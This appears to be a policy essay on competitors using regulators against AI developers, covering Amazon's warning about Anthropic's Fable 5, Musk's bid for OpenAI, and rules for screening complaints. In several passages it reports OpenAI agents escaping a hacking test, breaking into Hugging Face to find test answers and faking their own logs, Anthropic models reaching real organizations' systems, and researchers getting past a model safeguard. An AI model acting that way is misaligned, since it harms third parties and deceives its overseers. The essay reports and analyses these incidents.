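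The same month, Tesla asked a court to keep some of its crash data from the Washington Post. It argued that competitors could use the data to work out how many crashes each version of its software had been in.

After OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July 2026, Anthropic searched 141,000 of its own test logs for similar behaviour. It found three cases in which its models had reached the internet because of a mistake in the test setup and entered the systems of real organizations. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, described the search to California legislators, according to the hearing transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

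Anthropic's three incidents in 141,000 logs amount to about one in 47,000. A company with the same rate that checked only 10,000 logs would have about an 81% chance of finding nothing. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* similarly warned that other developers' silence didn't prove their models had behaved. A competitor that advertised its clean record against Anthropic's three incidents might have that record only because it had not looked for incidents.

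### How Fable 5 went off the market

Relations between Anthropic and the Trump administration were already bad when the company released Fable 5. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before the release. Officials were worried about who had access to Anthropic's Mythos models, which are unusually good at hacking. Amazon's warning therefore reached people who were already considering restrictions.

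According to a source close to Anthropic, the company had told the government several times that it planned to release Fable 5 on June 9, and the government had not objected. When Amazon's researchers found the flaw that week, they promptly told Anthropic.

On June 11, Jassy mentioned the flaw to White House officials during a call scheduled to discuss something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. He said he was also concerned about the hacking abilities of other companies' frontier models. Herrera and Nolan attribute this account of the calls to two sources familiar with Amazon.

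Amazon gave the government its researchers' report that evening, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. At least five other companies, which Axios does not name, contacted senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning.

On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without explaining the threat. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* instead links the 90-minute deadline to the written order, which arrived between 5 and 5:30 p.m.

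Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties in the order. The ban on foreign nationals applied even to Anthropic's own employees. By about 10 p.m., roughly a day after Jassy's conversation with Bessent, the company had switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend, but talks had stalled by Tuesday, June 16. On June 26 the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. The Commerce Department ended the export controls four days later, as Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* confirms.

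### Was the flaw serious?

Anthropic doesn't deny that Amazon's researchers got past a safeguard, but it says they reached only routine defensive work that the safeguard blocks as a precaution. Eight other models reproduced the exploit in Anthropic's tests, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, none of which the order restricted.

Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the cybersecurity company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and largely agreed with Anthropic. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report, and that AI models need to be able to help defenders with this kind of work. Her opinion is useful because she saw the evidence, but Anthropic chose to show it to her. Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, found both the original and the improved safeguards extraordinarily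 strong.

The strongest reply to Anthropic is that officials were worried about more than one demonstration. An administration official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they were less capable than Mythos. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, bypassing one safeguard might have exposed abilities that GPT-5.5 doesn't have. Anthropic says this technique revealed no such abilities. Officials would have needed time to check that, and they acted within about a day.

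A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" in Anthropic's response and said the shutdown would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports a similar account from David Sacks, the presidential adviser. Sacks said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that it imposed the controls reluctantly after he refused.

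If that is right, Amazon's warning started the process, but the argument with Anthropic determined the outcome. Anthropic would answer that it couldn't reasonably be expected to withdraw a product in 90 minutes over a threat nobody had described to it.

### Whether Amazon weaponized its warning

Amazon makes models that compete with Claude, so its report counts as one made by a competitor. Amazon weaponized the report only if it wanted the disruption itself.

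Amazon also had a lot to lose. It has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and supplies chips on which Anthropic trains and runs its models. Investors had recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion. With a hypothetical 10% stake, Amazon would lose $965 million on paper if the suspension reduced Anthropic's value by 1%. To make up for that, Amazon's own models would have to earn about $51 million in extra profit on each of the suspension's 19 days. The $965 million excludes lost sales of Claude through Amazon's cloud service.

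Several details suggest that Amazon wanted officials to deal with a security problem. It told Anthropic first, Amazon's chief executive raised the matter on a call about something else, and he said his concerns extended to other developers. But most of these details come from people familiar with Amazon, who had a reason to make its behaviour look innocent.

Other facts make Amazon's conduct look less cautious. Security researchers commonly give a software company weeks or months to fix a flaw before they publish it. Jassy spoke to the government two days after the release, so Anthropic had at most two days to respond. But Amazon was telling officials rather than the public, and anyone could already use the model. Herrera and Nolan think Jassy almost certainly knew about the tension between Anthropic and the administration, though they say it is unclear if he expected export controls.

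It is also unclear who started the testing. Politico quoted a source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, according to Nolan. Amazon's spokesperson said only that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks. If officials did ask, it is less likely that Amazon planned to cause a delay.

Even less is known about the other five companies. Some may have been competitors, and others customers worried about their own networks. If all five were just passing on Amazon's finding, officials had one piece of evidence, not six. Semafor reported that the government suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the flaw, but could not say what the suspicion was based on. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with it.

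The public evidence doesn't show that Amazon weaponized the report, though its motive remains unknown. A malicious competitor with the same report and phone numbers could have caused the same 19 days of process harm, because the procedure didn't depend on why Amazon had called.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on July 16, 2026, reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into the company's servers and that the company had informed law enforcement. Hugging Face didn't know which model was behind the attack, so it couldn't have been trying to hurt a particular developer.

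OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when its agents escaped. They broke into parts of Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, apparently looking for answers to the test. OpenAI didn't yet know its agents were responsible when Hugging Face announced the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, it contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe.

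OpenAI's monitoring detected suspicious activity inside the company on July 19, six days after the break-in ended. The next day, its investigators found Hugging Face passwords and other credentials among files the agents had left on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of them after the attack, which helped the companies realize they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its role on July 21. The fifteen attorneys general concluded that Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible.

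OpenAI acknowledges that some earlier signs could have led it to respond sooner. It stopped the tests and later shut down the unreleased model that had done most of the hacking. It says the incident did not affect the availability of its products, so it apparently lost no days of sales even though a break-in had actually occurred. Anthropic had lost 19 days of sales over a warning about a possible danger.

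Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, told the legislators on August 10 that the incident had not met SB 53's threshold for mandatory reporting and that the state knew of it through voluntary disclosure. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, asked whether OES had received any reports through its website. Snow replied that OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, but did not say that it had received any. Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

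SB 53 excludes only tests designed to provoke a model into deceiving its developer, not all safety evaluations, as KQED suggests in explaining the gap. OpenAI was testing hacking. According to the news site Mission Local, the research nonprofit METR found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Someone could therefore argue that the incident belonged to SB 53's fourth category, though OES evidently disagrees, and they would also have to show that the incident revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

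Hugging Face's chief executive called on August 3 for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) reports that eighteen days later OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and testing. OpenAI's proposal would cover "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. The word "could" would extend the law to near misses, which are useful to regulators. But it would also further penalize developers with better detection, since a careless developer is more likely to overlook a near miss than a successful attack.

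### What a ban on reports from the industry would have hidden

Regulators could prevent abuse by barring AI companies from reporting each other. A broad ban would have applied to Hugging Face, an AI company that hosts freely available alternatives to OpenAI's models. In its account of the attack, Hugging Face advised companies to keep a capable model they can run on their own computers. The advice was sensible, since commercial models had refused to help analyze the attack, but it also favoured the kind of model Hugging Face hosts.

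Under such a ban, the FBI would not have received Hugging Face's report. OpenAI would still have had its own alert on July 19, and the two companies could still have compared their evidence and would probably have found the connection. But the authorities would then have heard about it only if OpenAI told them, and in California's view OpenAI had no duty to report it to the state.

If the ban had also kept Hugging Face from publishing its account, other incidents might have stayed hidden. Anthropic searched its logs because of the attack and found three cases it hadn't noticed before. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) describes that search as a response to OpenAI's disclosure. Meta disclosed a similar breakout within days. These companies might have discovered the problems later on their own, but none had announced them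 before.

OpenAI's disclosures were also incomplete. The company let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate the agents' behaviour, but limited them to 18 days of agent activity, although it had noticed irregular behaviour as early as May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. Reuters later connected OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed.

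A narrower ban could let victims report while barring reports from competitors that merely test each other's products. Hugging Face could then have gone to the FBI, but Amazon could have told only Anthropic about its finding. That would probably have saved Anthropic the 19 days, and if Anthropic is right about the flaw, the public would have lost little. But officials couldn't have known on June 11 that the flaw was minor. A competitor's researchers may also find a dangerous flaw before anyone exploits it, while victims can report only after an attack.

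## Reviews of what a company's assets are worth

When OpenAI planned to remove its business from its parent charity's control, state officials had to check that the charity would get a fair price. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, asked the officials to push for an auction and then led a $97.4 billion bid, which OpenAI called a sham.

### Why officials check the price

If a company's managers sell its assets too cheaply, the shareholders can sue. A charity has no shareholders, and the people who run it may end up owning part of the business that buys its assets. State attorneys general therefore check the price on behalf of the public, which helped pay for the assets through tax deductions.

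In 1993 Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, moved most of its business into a for-profit company without setting up a charity to receive the value of that business. Regulators and consumer groups objected, and in 1996 two health foundations received about $3 billion.

At OpenAI, the price was linked to safety. From 2019, the nonprofit's board controlled a for-profit company whose investors' returns were capped. Because the board's duty was to OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, it could in principle hold back a dangerous model even if investors lost money. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed ending that control and instead giving the nonprofit shares in a *public benefit corporation*, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, both reviewed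 the plan.

An appraiser can estimate what a buyer would pay for control of a company, but that estimate leaves out what the power to stop a dangerous model is worth to the public, which benefits most from it. A charity that sold this power for $100 billion could fund a lot of safety research, but it could not make its former company act on the results.

An auction has the same weakness, since it favours the richest bidder over the most careful one. In its counterclaims against Musk, OpenAI (2025) cited a study in which xAI scored zero out of five for risk management. OpenAI had an interest in citing the study, but an official running an auction would still have needed to consider the score.

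### How a bid can do harm without closing

In a hypothetical case, a charity controls a company worth $160 billion. Its advisers think it should get 25% of the shares, worth $40 billion, for giving up control. A competitor then offers the charity $60 billion, having spent only lawyers' fees to make the offer. An attorney general who approves the original deal now has to explain why the charity turned down another $20 billion. To match the offer in shares, the company would have to give the charity 37.5%, which would reduce the other investors' holdings from $120 billion to $100 billion.

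The competitor's bid is good for the public if the competitor would really pay, because a genuine offer is better evidence of value than an appraiser's opinion. But a bid it wouldn't honor sets a false price floor, and the investors may abandon the deal rather than give up $20 billion. That could leave the charity with less than the advisers first proposed.

A bid can also prolong the review, since officials must check whether the bidder has the money and whether the two offers are comparable. The company can keep selling its models in the meantime, but it may have promised investors that the deal would close by a certain date. According to Tong's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, OpenAI had to finish restructuring by the end of 2025 to secure a $40 billion funding round.

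Uncertainty about who will own a company can make raising money more expensive. A company worth $260 billion that raises $40 billion gives the new investors 13.3% of its shares. If a hostile bid makes them value it at $240 billion, they will want 14.3%. That extra percentage point costs the existing shareholders almost $3 billion if the company was in fact worth $260 billion.

Finally, serious buyers ask to inspect a company's records. A competitor might want to see those even if it had no intention of buying.

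### The auction request and the bid

Musk sued OpenAI in federal court in August 2024, claiming that it had betrayed the charitable purpose for which he had donated roughly $40 million. On January 7, 2025, his lawyer Marc Toberoff wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, asking them to have competitive bidding set a fair price for the charity's assets, according to Reuters' *Musk asks state AGs to auction off OpenAI stake in nonprofit restructuring*. OpenAI accused Musk of "lawfare" and said independent financial advisers would determine the value. Meta, another competitor, had already urged California to block the restructuring.

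The request seemed reasonable, because advisers hired by OpenAI might favour a low valuation and bidding would test it. But Musk could bid in the auction he was asking for, and might have ended up owning his main competitor.

On February 10, Musk, xAI and a group of investors offered $97.375 billion for the nonprofit's assets. According to *Elon Musk sets May 10 deadline* (Mathews, 2025), the buyers expected to pay entirely in cash and gave OpenAI three months to respond. They wanted access to its books, records and key staff, and planned to examine its financial projections. The final price would depend on negotiation, so OpenAI could not simply have accepted the letter and demanded the money.

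OpenAI's counterclaims set out several reasons for thinking the bid was a sham:

- The letter contained no evidence that the group could pay.
- Musk's lawyer gave the letter to the Wall Street Journal before it reached OpenAI's board.
- The bid came while OpenAI was raising money and talking to both attorneys general.
- Ron Baron, one of the investors, said in a television interview that he had committed only $5 million, and suggested that the aim was to get "behind the wall" at OpenAI.
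- The price was a joke about a character in a science fiction novel.

These are one side's allegations. Baron's remark is the most damaging, because it describes a benefit that Musk could get without buying anything. The joke proves little, because a buyer can pick a silly number within the range it is willing to pay, and OpenAI's investors had valued the whole company at $157 billion four months earlier.

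OpenAI's board unanimously rejected the offer on February 14. OpenAI had paid for legal and financial advice and used senior employees' time, but the formal process lasted only four days. The bid did not obviously deter investors either. Seven weeks after the bid, OpenAI announced the $40 billion round at a valuation of $300 billion, nearly twice the October figure. The terms might have been better without Musk, but no public evidence shows by how much.

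Toberoff later explained that Musk didn't want to buy OpenAI if its nonprofit structure stayed as it was. On this account, Musk thought OpenAI should remain a charity, but if it was going to sell, it should sell at a market price. That position makes sense for a worried donor, but it would also suit a competitor who wanted to make the restructuring as expensive as possible.

### California keeps its distance from Musk

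Musk had also asked the court to halt the restructuring until trial. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused on March 4 in her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). Musk had no signed contract, only emails in which he and the other founders discussed OpenAI's nonprofit aims. She called it a "toss-up" whether he could prove that the emails created a charitable trust. She also said that his bid undermined his claim that a transfer of the assets would cause irreparable harm.

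But she thought that if OpenAI had made binding promises to its donors, stopping it from breaking them would serve the public, and she offered to hold an early trial on that claim. She let Musk pursue it as a donor. She rejected his separate request over alleged self-dealing, because under California law only the attorney general and certain people with a formal connection to the charity or the attorney general's permission can bring such claims. Musk had asked for that permission and received no answer.

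In April the California attorney general's office declined to join Musk's lawsuit. Tong reports that the office said Musk had not adequately shown that joining would benefit the public, and that he seemed to want OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes. Toberoff replied that the office had misunderstood the bid and pointed out that labour groups, charities and former OpenAI employees also opposed the restructuring.

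Despite its doubts about Musk, the office continued its own review of OpenAI. It could treat the two separately because it already had the authority to investigate and didn't need Musk's lawsuit to obtain evidence. The office had months, during which OpenAI stayed in business, whereas officials in the Fable 5 case had about a day to judge a competitor's warning.

### The "sham bid" counterclaims

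OpenAI had filed its counterclaims on April 9. It accused Musk and xAI of unfair competition and of interfering with its relationships with investors, employees and customers. It asked for damages and an order against further attacks.

"Sham" has a looser meaning here than in the antitrust test for petitions. Musk sent the letter of intent to OpenAI's board, not to an official, although he knew officials were reviewing the price. OpenAI sued mainly under California law and did not have to prove that Musk had filed an objectively baseless petition.

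Musk asked the judge to dismiss the counterclaims, but she refused on August 12, 2025, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court* (2025). California's litigation privilege generally protects people from civil suits over what they say in connection with a court case, so that they can argue freely. *Musk Must Mount Fight Against UCL Counterclaims In OpenAI Suit, Judge Says* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that she found promoting the bid in the media too far removed from advocacy in court for the privilege to cover it. *Musk suffers setback in US suit against OpenAI, Microsoft over for-profit transition* (Swift, 2025) also says the surviving claims concern the public release of the letter.

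The court allowed OpenAI to try to prove its allegations but did not find that the bid was a sham. The distinction between statements made in court and statements made to the press is useful because a bid unsettles investors only if they hear about it. The same distinction could expose an honest complainant who talks to journalists to legal claims, though they might have other defences, including the right to free speech.

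### What the attorneys general obtained

In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. It completed a different restructuring on October 28. Kathy Jennings of Delaware issued a statement of no objection, and Rob Bonta of California signed an agreement with the company.

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the new public benefit corporation and can remove them. The directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' financial interests on safety and security issues. A safety committee of the Foundation can stop a model's release. A review that began with the value of a charity's assets produced some of the most specific safety commitments any American official has obtained from a frontier developer.

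The Foundation also received about 26% of the shares. Whether that was more than Musk had offered depends on the date of the valuation.

| Date | Value of OpenAI | Value of a 26% stake | Stake as a share of Musk's bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $157 billion | $41 billion | 42% |
| March 2025 | $300 billion | $78 billion | 80% |
| October 2025 | $500 billion | $130 billion | 134% |

In February 2025, Musk's bid would have set a high minimum value for a stake of this size. Eight months later it was out of date because OpenAI had become much more valuable. The comparison is also imperfect because he offered cash for everything the nonprofit owned, including control, whereas the Foundation received shares and kept control.

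The review took ten months from the detailed plan to the final agreements, but OpenAI met its end-of-year deadline. The public record doesn't show that Musk's bid lengthened the review. Removing a charity's control over a company of this size would have required a long review anyway, and many other groups were objecting.

### The trial and what it left undecided

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that Gonzalez Rogers let Musk's charitable trust claim go to trial, though she described the evidence as unclear.

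In January 2025, Musk asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to put OpenAI's assets up for auction. In April 2026, the month the trial began, OpenAI asked the same two offices to investigate Musk for anti-competitive conduct.

Musk narrowed his case shortly before trial. Mekelburg and Burnson (2026), in *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*, report that only two of his original 26 claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, went to the jury. He sought as much as $134 billion, to be paid to OpenAI's charitable arm, and wanted the court to remove Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, from their posts. Musk would not have collected the money, but xAI would still have gained from a competitor losing that much money and its two top executives.

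On May 18, after a three-week trial, nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, quotes the judge as saying that so much evidence supported the finding that she had been ready to "dismiss on the spot".

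The verdict form reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) shows that the jurors answered only the questions about the time limit. They did not decide whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI had breached it, or whether Altman and Brockman had unjustly enriched themselves. The trial also left open whether 26% was a fair share for the Foundation and whether Musk's bid had been genuine.

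Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* (2026). The judge suggested that the appeal, which would go to the Ninth Circuit, would be difficult because the date on which Musk's time to sue ran out was a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn those findings. By late May his lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible second phase in the trial court on his antitrust claims, according to Swift's *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (2026). The verdict also left OpenAI's counterclaims unresolved because they were not part of the trial.

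### Was the bid a weapon?

Musk's conduct is a hard test of the definition of weaponization because he could have gained from the decision, the process, or both. A ruling that stopped the restructuring would have weakened a competitor, but under the definition, wanting that ruling is not abuse, even for selfish reasons.

The same goes for part of OpenAI's complaint, that Musk was trying to raise the floor for the nonprofit's valuation. One purpose of a valuation review is to secure a higher price for the charity, so a competitor who honestly offers more is helping the officials. OpenAI's better argument is that the bidders never intended to pay and wanted to frighten investors and see its records. They would have gained those benefits from the process itself.

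The lawsuit looks less like weaponization than the bid does. Goldman quotes her colleague Jeremy Kahn, who had long assumed that Musk was suing for the sake of suing and was surprised that he didn't settle. A plaintiff who only wanted to cause trouble would have had less reason to testify for three days and risk a public defeat. But OpenAI says that Musk withdrew an earlier version of the suit in June 2024, the day before a hearing on whether to dismiss it, and filed a new one two months later.

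Musk's delay in suing also counts somewhat against him. If a three-year limit had expired by August 2024, it must have begun by August 2021, well before he founded xAI in March 2023. Musk says OpenAI's leaders deceived him, while OpenAI says he objected only once he had a company to promote. But he made the auction request within two weeks of OpenAI's detailed plan and could hardly have made it sooner.

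Each company also accused the other of driving away investors. Musk claimed that OpenAI had told its backers not to fund competitors such as xAI, which Altman denied. The judge found no good evidence of an agreement to boycott xAI, and noted that it had raised more than $11 billion. OpenAI also struggled to show that the bid had hurt its own fundraising. Both companies continued to raise enormous sums during the litigation, and both also turned to the attorneys general.

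An official who ignored every request from an interested party would have ignored both companies and could have missed a sound argument. In January 2024, a year before Musk's auction request, Public Citizen, a consumer group that doesn't compete with OpenAI, had asked California to examine OpenAI's charitable status. It too argued that the public should receive full value for the charity's assets. It remained critical after the October agreements because it doubted that the Foundation would be independent of the business it was supposed to control.

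## Safeguards that screen who files and what they must show

An authority that accepts filings from competitors can demand evidence under oath, ask who is paying for the filing, or fine companies that abuse the process. Each of these conditions will stop some good filings along with the bad ones, because honest people also lack proof, miss formalities and fear lawsuits.

### The price of a lost warning

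Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI regulator receives 100 filings a year and 8 of them are valid. A filter removes 90% of the invalid filings and 25% of the valid ones, so it stops about 83 bad filings and loses 2 good ones. If B is the cost of a bad filing and V is the cost of losing a valid one, the filter is worthwhile only if

2 × V < 82.8 × B

which means that V has to be less than about 41 times B.

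If a bad filing costs $50,000 of staff time, the limit for V is about $2.1 million. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk starts at $1 billion in property damage. A lost warning with even a 1% chance of preventing a disaster of that size would have been worth $10 million, so the filter would do more harm than good. But if each bad filing took a model off the market for 18 days and cost its developer $180 million, the limit would be about $7.5 billion. Strict filters therefore make most sense where a filing can stop a product by itself, and an authority that doesn't give filings that power can read more of them.

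Making a condition easier for honest filers usually improves a filter more than making it stricter for everyone. Catching 99% of the bad filings instead of 90% raises the limit only from 41 to 46 times B, while halving the share of valid filings lost raises it from 41 to 83 times B.

The result depends heavily on the share of filings that are valid. The invented 8% matches the share of petitions that the FDA granted in Carrier and Minniti's count. Germany's government assumed that only roughly 10% of the letters in which companies accuse each other of unfair trading were abusive in 2017, according to a Bundestag document that also says reliable figures don't exist. If 90 of 100 filings were valid, the same filter would stop 9 bad ones and block more than 22 valid ones. It would be worthwhile only if blocking a valid warning did less than half as much harm as letting a bad filing through.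 Some of the German letters are mistaken without being abusive, so the share of valid ones was probably below 90%. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI complaints.

Where a missed warning could be catastrophic, officials should still read filings that fail a screening condition. The failure should affect how soon they read a filing and what they do about it. Competitors would respond by calling every flaw catastrophic. Officials can limit this by giving priority only to filings that describe what the model did and how to reproduce it.

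### Evidence under oath

The simplest safeguard is to require a named person who knows the facts to swear to them and attach the evidence. For a flaw in an AI model, the evidence would include the model version, the prompts, the outputs and the number of attempts, so that an engineer at the agency could repeat the test. A competitor that has found a real flaw already has this material, so the requirement should deter few valid warnings. Because the statement is sworn, a person who lies in it can also be prosecuted.

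But a company can tell the truth and still file only for the effects of the process. This may be one reason the FDA's certification rule did not reduce the number of petitions, as Carrier found. OpenSky Industries is an extreme example. In 2021 a jury ordered Intel to pay VLSI Technology more than $2 billion for infringing two patents. OpenSky, a new company, then asked the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) to cancel one of them. The office's director, Kathi Vidal, found that OpenSky had abused the process to try to extract money from both VLSI and Intel, according to her later order on legal fees (USPTO, 2023). But she also upheld a finding that the challenge was "compelling and meritorious", according to IPWatchdog's *Vidal Awards VLSI Attorney Fees for OpenSky Abuse* (2024). An evidence rule would rightly have let OpenSky's challenge through, because its case against the patent was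 strong.

A strict evidence rule can also exclude people who know only part of what happened. Hugging Face could prove that an AI agent had broken into its servers, but not whose model it was. The rule should therefore apply fully to a company that asks for a restriction on a competitor, and much more loosely to one that only passes on information.

A determined competitor would swear to facts that are true but trivial, or overwhelm the agency with attachments. A page limit would deal with the attachments, but screening out trivial filings requires a different safeguard.

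### Who is behind a filing

An authority can ask whether the filer, or anyone who paid for or directed the filing, competes with the accused developer or would profit from a fall in its value. It should also ask where the finding came from, so that officials don't count five reports of the same test as separate evidence. An honest competitor can answer these questions in a paragraph, and officials can use the answers to decide how much checking a claim needs.

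American patent law already has a version of this rule. A company that challenges a patent at the USPTO must name every "real party in interest", roughly anyone on whose behalf it is acting. At an appeal hearing in 2026, VLSI's lawyer argued that OpenSky must have had undisclosed funding, because someone seemed to have created it solely to challenge VLSI's patent. He said nobody could find out whether OpenSky was a shell for others, because it had disobeyed orders to hand over documents, according to Fed Circuit Blog (2026). A disclosure rule is weak if a company loses less by refusing to answer than by answering.

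The accused company may not be able to enforce the disclosure rule either. After FedEx sued Roambee over a patent, Qualcomm, which was not part of that lawsuit, challenged the patent at the USPTO. IP Update reports that in April 2026 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, ruled that it could not review objections about unnamed parties when those objections are closely tied to the office's decision to open a review. This stops the accused company from using the rule to cause delays of its own, but leaves enforcement almost entirely to the agency.

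A competitor could still evade these questions by paying a group's general expenses. But asking a group to name every donor would identify many people with no connection to a competitor, as the dispute over OpenAI's subpoenas showed. It is better to keep the questions narrow and penalize false answers heavily.

### Telling the developer first

Requiring complainants to notify the accused company first gives it a chance to fix a flaw, or point out a mistake, before officials get involved. Under German unfair competition law, a company that thinks a competitor is breaking the rules normally starts with a warning letter (*Abmahnung*). The letter asks the competitor to promise in writing to stop, to accept a contractual penalty for any repetition, and to pay the sender's legal costs. The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, describes these letters as a quick and cheap way to avoid lawsuits.

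The costs and penalties also gave some senders an income, which the 2020 reform tried to cut off. According to the summary of the government's bill that the Bundesrat (2019) printed, the aims were to limit who could bring claims, reduce the financial incentives, increase transparency and make counterclaims easier. The law that followed has these main rules:

- Competitors cannot recover their legal costs for many breaches of online information duties, or for privacy breaches by smaller companies.
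- For those breaches, a competitor cannot demand a contractual penalty in its first letter to a company with fewer than 100 employees. Penalties for minor breaches by such companies cannot exceed €1,000.
- Only competitors that do a significant amount of business can bring claims, and trade associations need at least 75 member companies and a place on an official list.
- A letter must explain who the sender is and what the recipient did wrong. Someone who receives an unjustified or defective letter can claim the cost of defending against it.

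The reform drew criticism from both directions. In VGSD's *Gemeinsame Stellungnahme zum Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung des fairen Wettbewerbs* (2019), small-business groups called the government's goal of halving the number of abusive letters too modest and expected the bill to help dubious associations that send warning letters. This is a serious risk, because the ban on recovering costs applies to competitors but not to associations. The Wettbewerbszentrale, an industry body that takes action against unfair competition, replied that a few "black sheep" had discredited a system that rightly stops tens of thousands of breaches a year. Rätze (2020), in *Gesetz zur Stärkung des (un)fairen Wettbewerbs*, warned that honest senders now risked counterclaims and could lose a sound case if a court found their letter abusive.

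It is hard to tell who was right. The justice ministry commissioned a study of whether abusive letters had fallen by half and published it in June 2022 (BMJ's *Evaluierung der Regelungen zur Verhinderung des Abmahnmissbrauchs*), but most warning letters are private, and the surveys of their recipients are not representative. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in March 2024 that the special rule against abuse does not cover claims for contractual penalties, for which courts must use the general principle of good faith (BGH, 2024). This leaves a gap in the reform, since a sender who already has a signed promise can collect money without facing that rule.

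An AI regulator could copy the notice but should not allow private settlements. If Larch found that Birch's model gave instructions for a nerve agent, Birch could pay Larch to keep quiet, and the public would remain in danger. A competitor should therefore send its evidence to the developer and the authority at the same time, and the authority could give the developer a day or two to answer before acting, unless the matter is urgent. In June 2026, Anthropic received Amazon's finding before officials did, but Anthropic says the government never explained what threat officials were worried about. Sending both the same document would reduce such confusion.

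A company that wanted to cause trouble could send the developer a vague notice late on a Friday before filing, or skip the notice by claiming that every flaw was too urgent to wait. Requiring the notice to include all the evidence would prevent the first tactic. To address the second, the rules could require the filer to explain the urgency under oath. Employees and small research groups need an exemption from the notice requirement, because advance notice would give the developer time to retaliate.

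### Repeat filings and early dismissal

German law also treats it as a sign of abuse when a competitor sends a number of warning letters about the same rule that is out of proportion to its business, or when it doesn't appear to bear the financial risk of its claims. The first test works against a tiny online shop that sends thousands of letters, but it would do little against a large frontier developer, whose business could justify almost any number of complaints.

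A fixed limit on repeat complaints is easier to apply. For example, a company that had lost three complaints against the same competitor within a year might need new evidence before officials opened a fourth. The company could evade this limit by filing through affiliates or by putting twenty allegations into one document, so it would help to count affiliates together and allegations separately. But the limit should never block evidence of a new danger, because a company whose earlier complaints all failed may still file a valid one.

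Early dismissal deals with filings one at a time. German courts can throw out an abusive claim without considering whether the defendant broke the law. Dismissal doesn't help recipients of warning letters who pay, because their cases never reach a court.

An allegation of abuse also takes time to answer. In March 2026 the Landgericht Düsseldorf (2026), a regional court, could consider a consumer association's claims only after rejecting the argument that the association was abusing its rights. The case had been pending since August 2024, and the association was seeking €243.51 and an order to stop a practice. An early-dismissal rule that depends on motive can therefore be used to delay a valid complaint. The FDA had the opposite problem. Its power of summary denial also required a finding about purpose, and the agency did not use it for years.

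A better test is whether the authority would act if every fact in the filing were true, whatever the filer's motive. American courts apply a similar test to lawsuits. VDPP, a company that owned patents but made no products, sued Volkswagen for infringement, and a Texas court dismissed the case because the complaint did not state a valid claim. An AI regulator could use such a test to dismiss trivial complaints within hours, such as one about a missing paragraph in a safety framework. A competitor could still get past the test by exaggerating, but having to swear to its evidence would discourage this.

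### Making abusers pay

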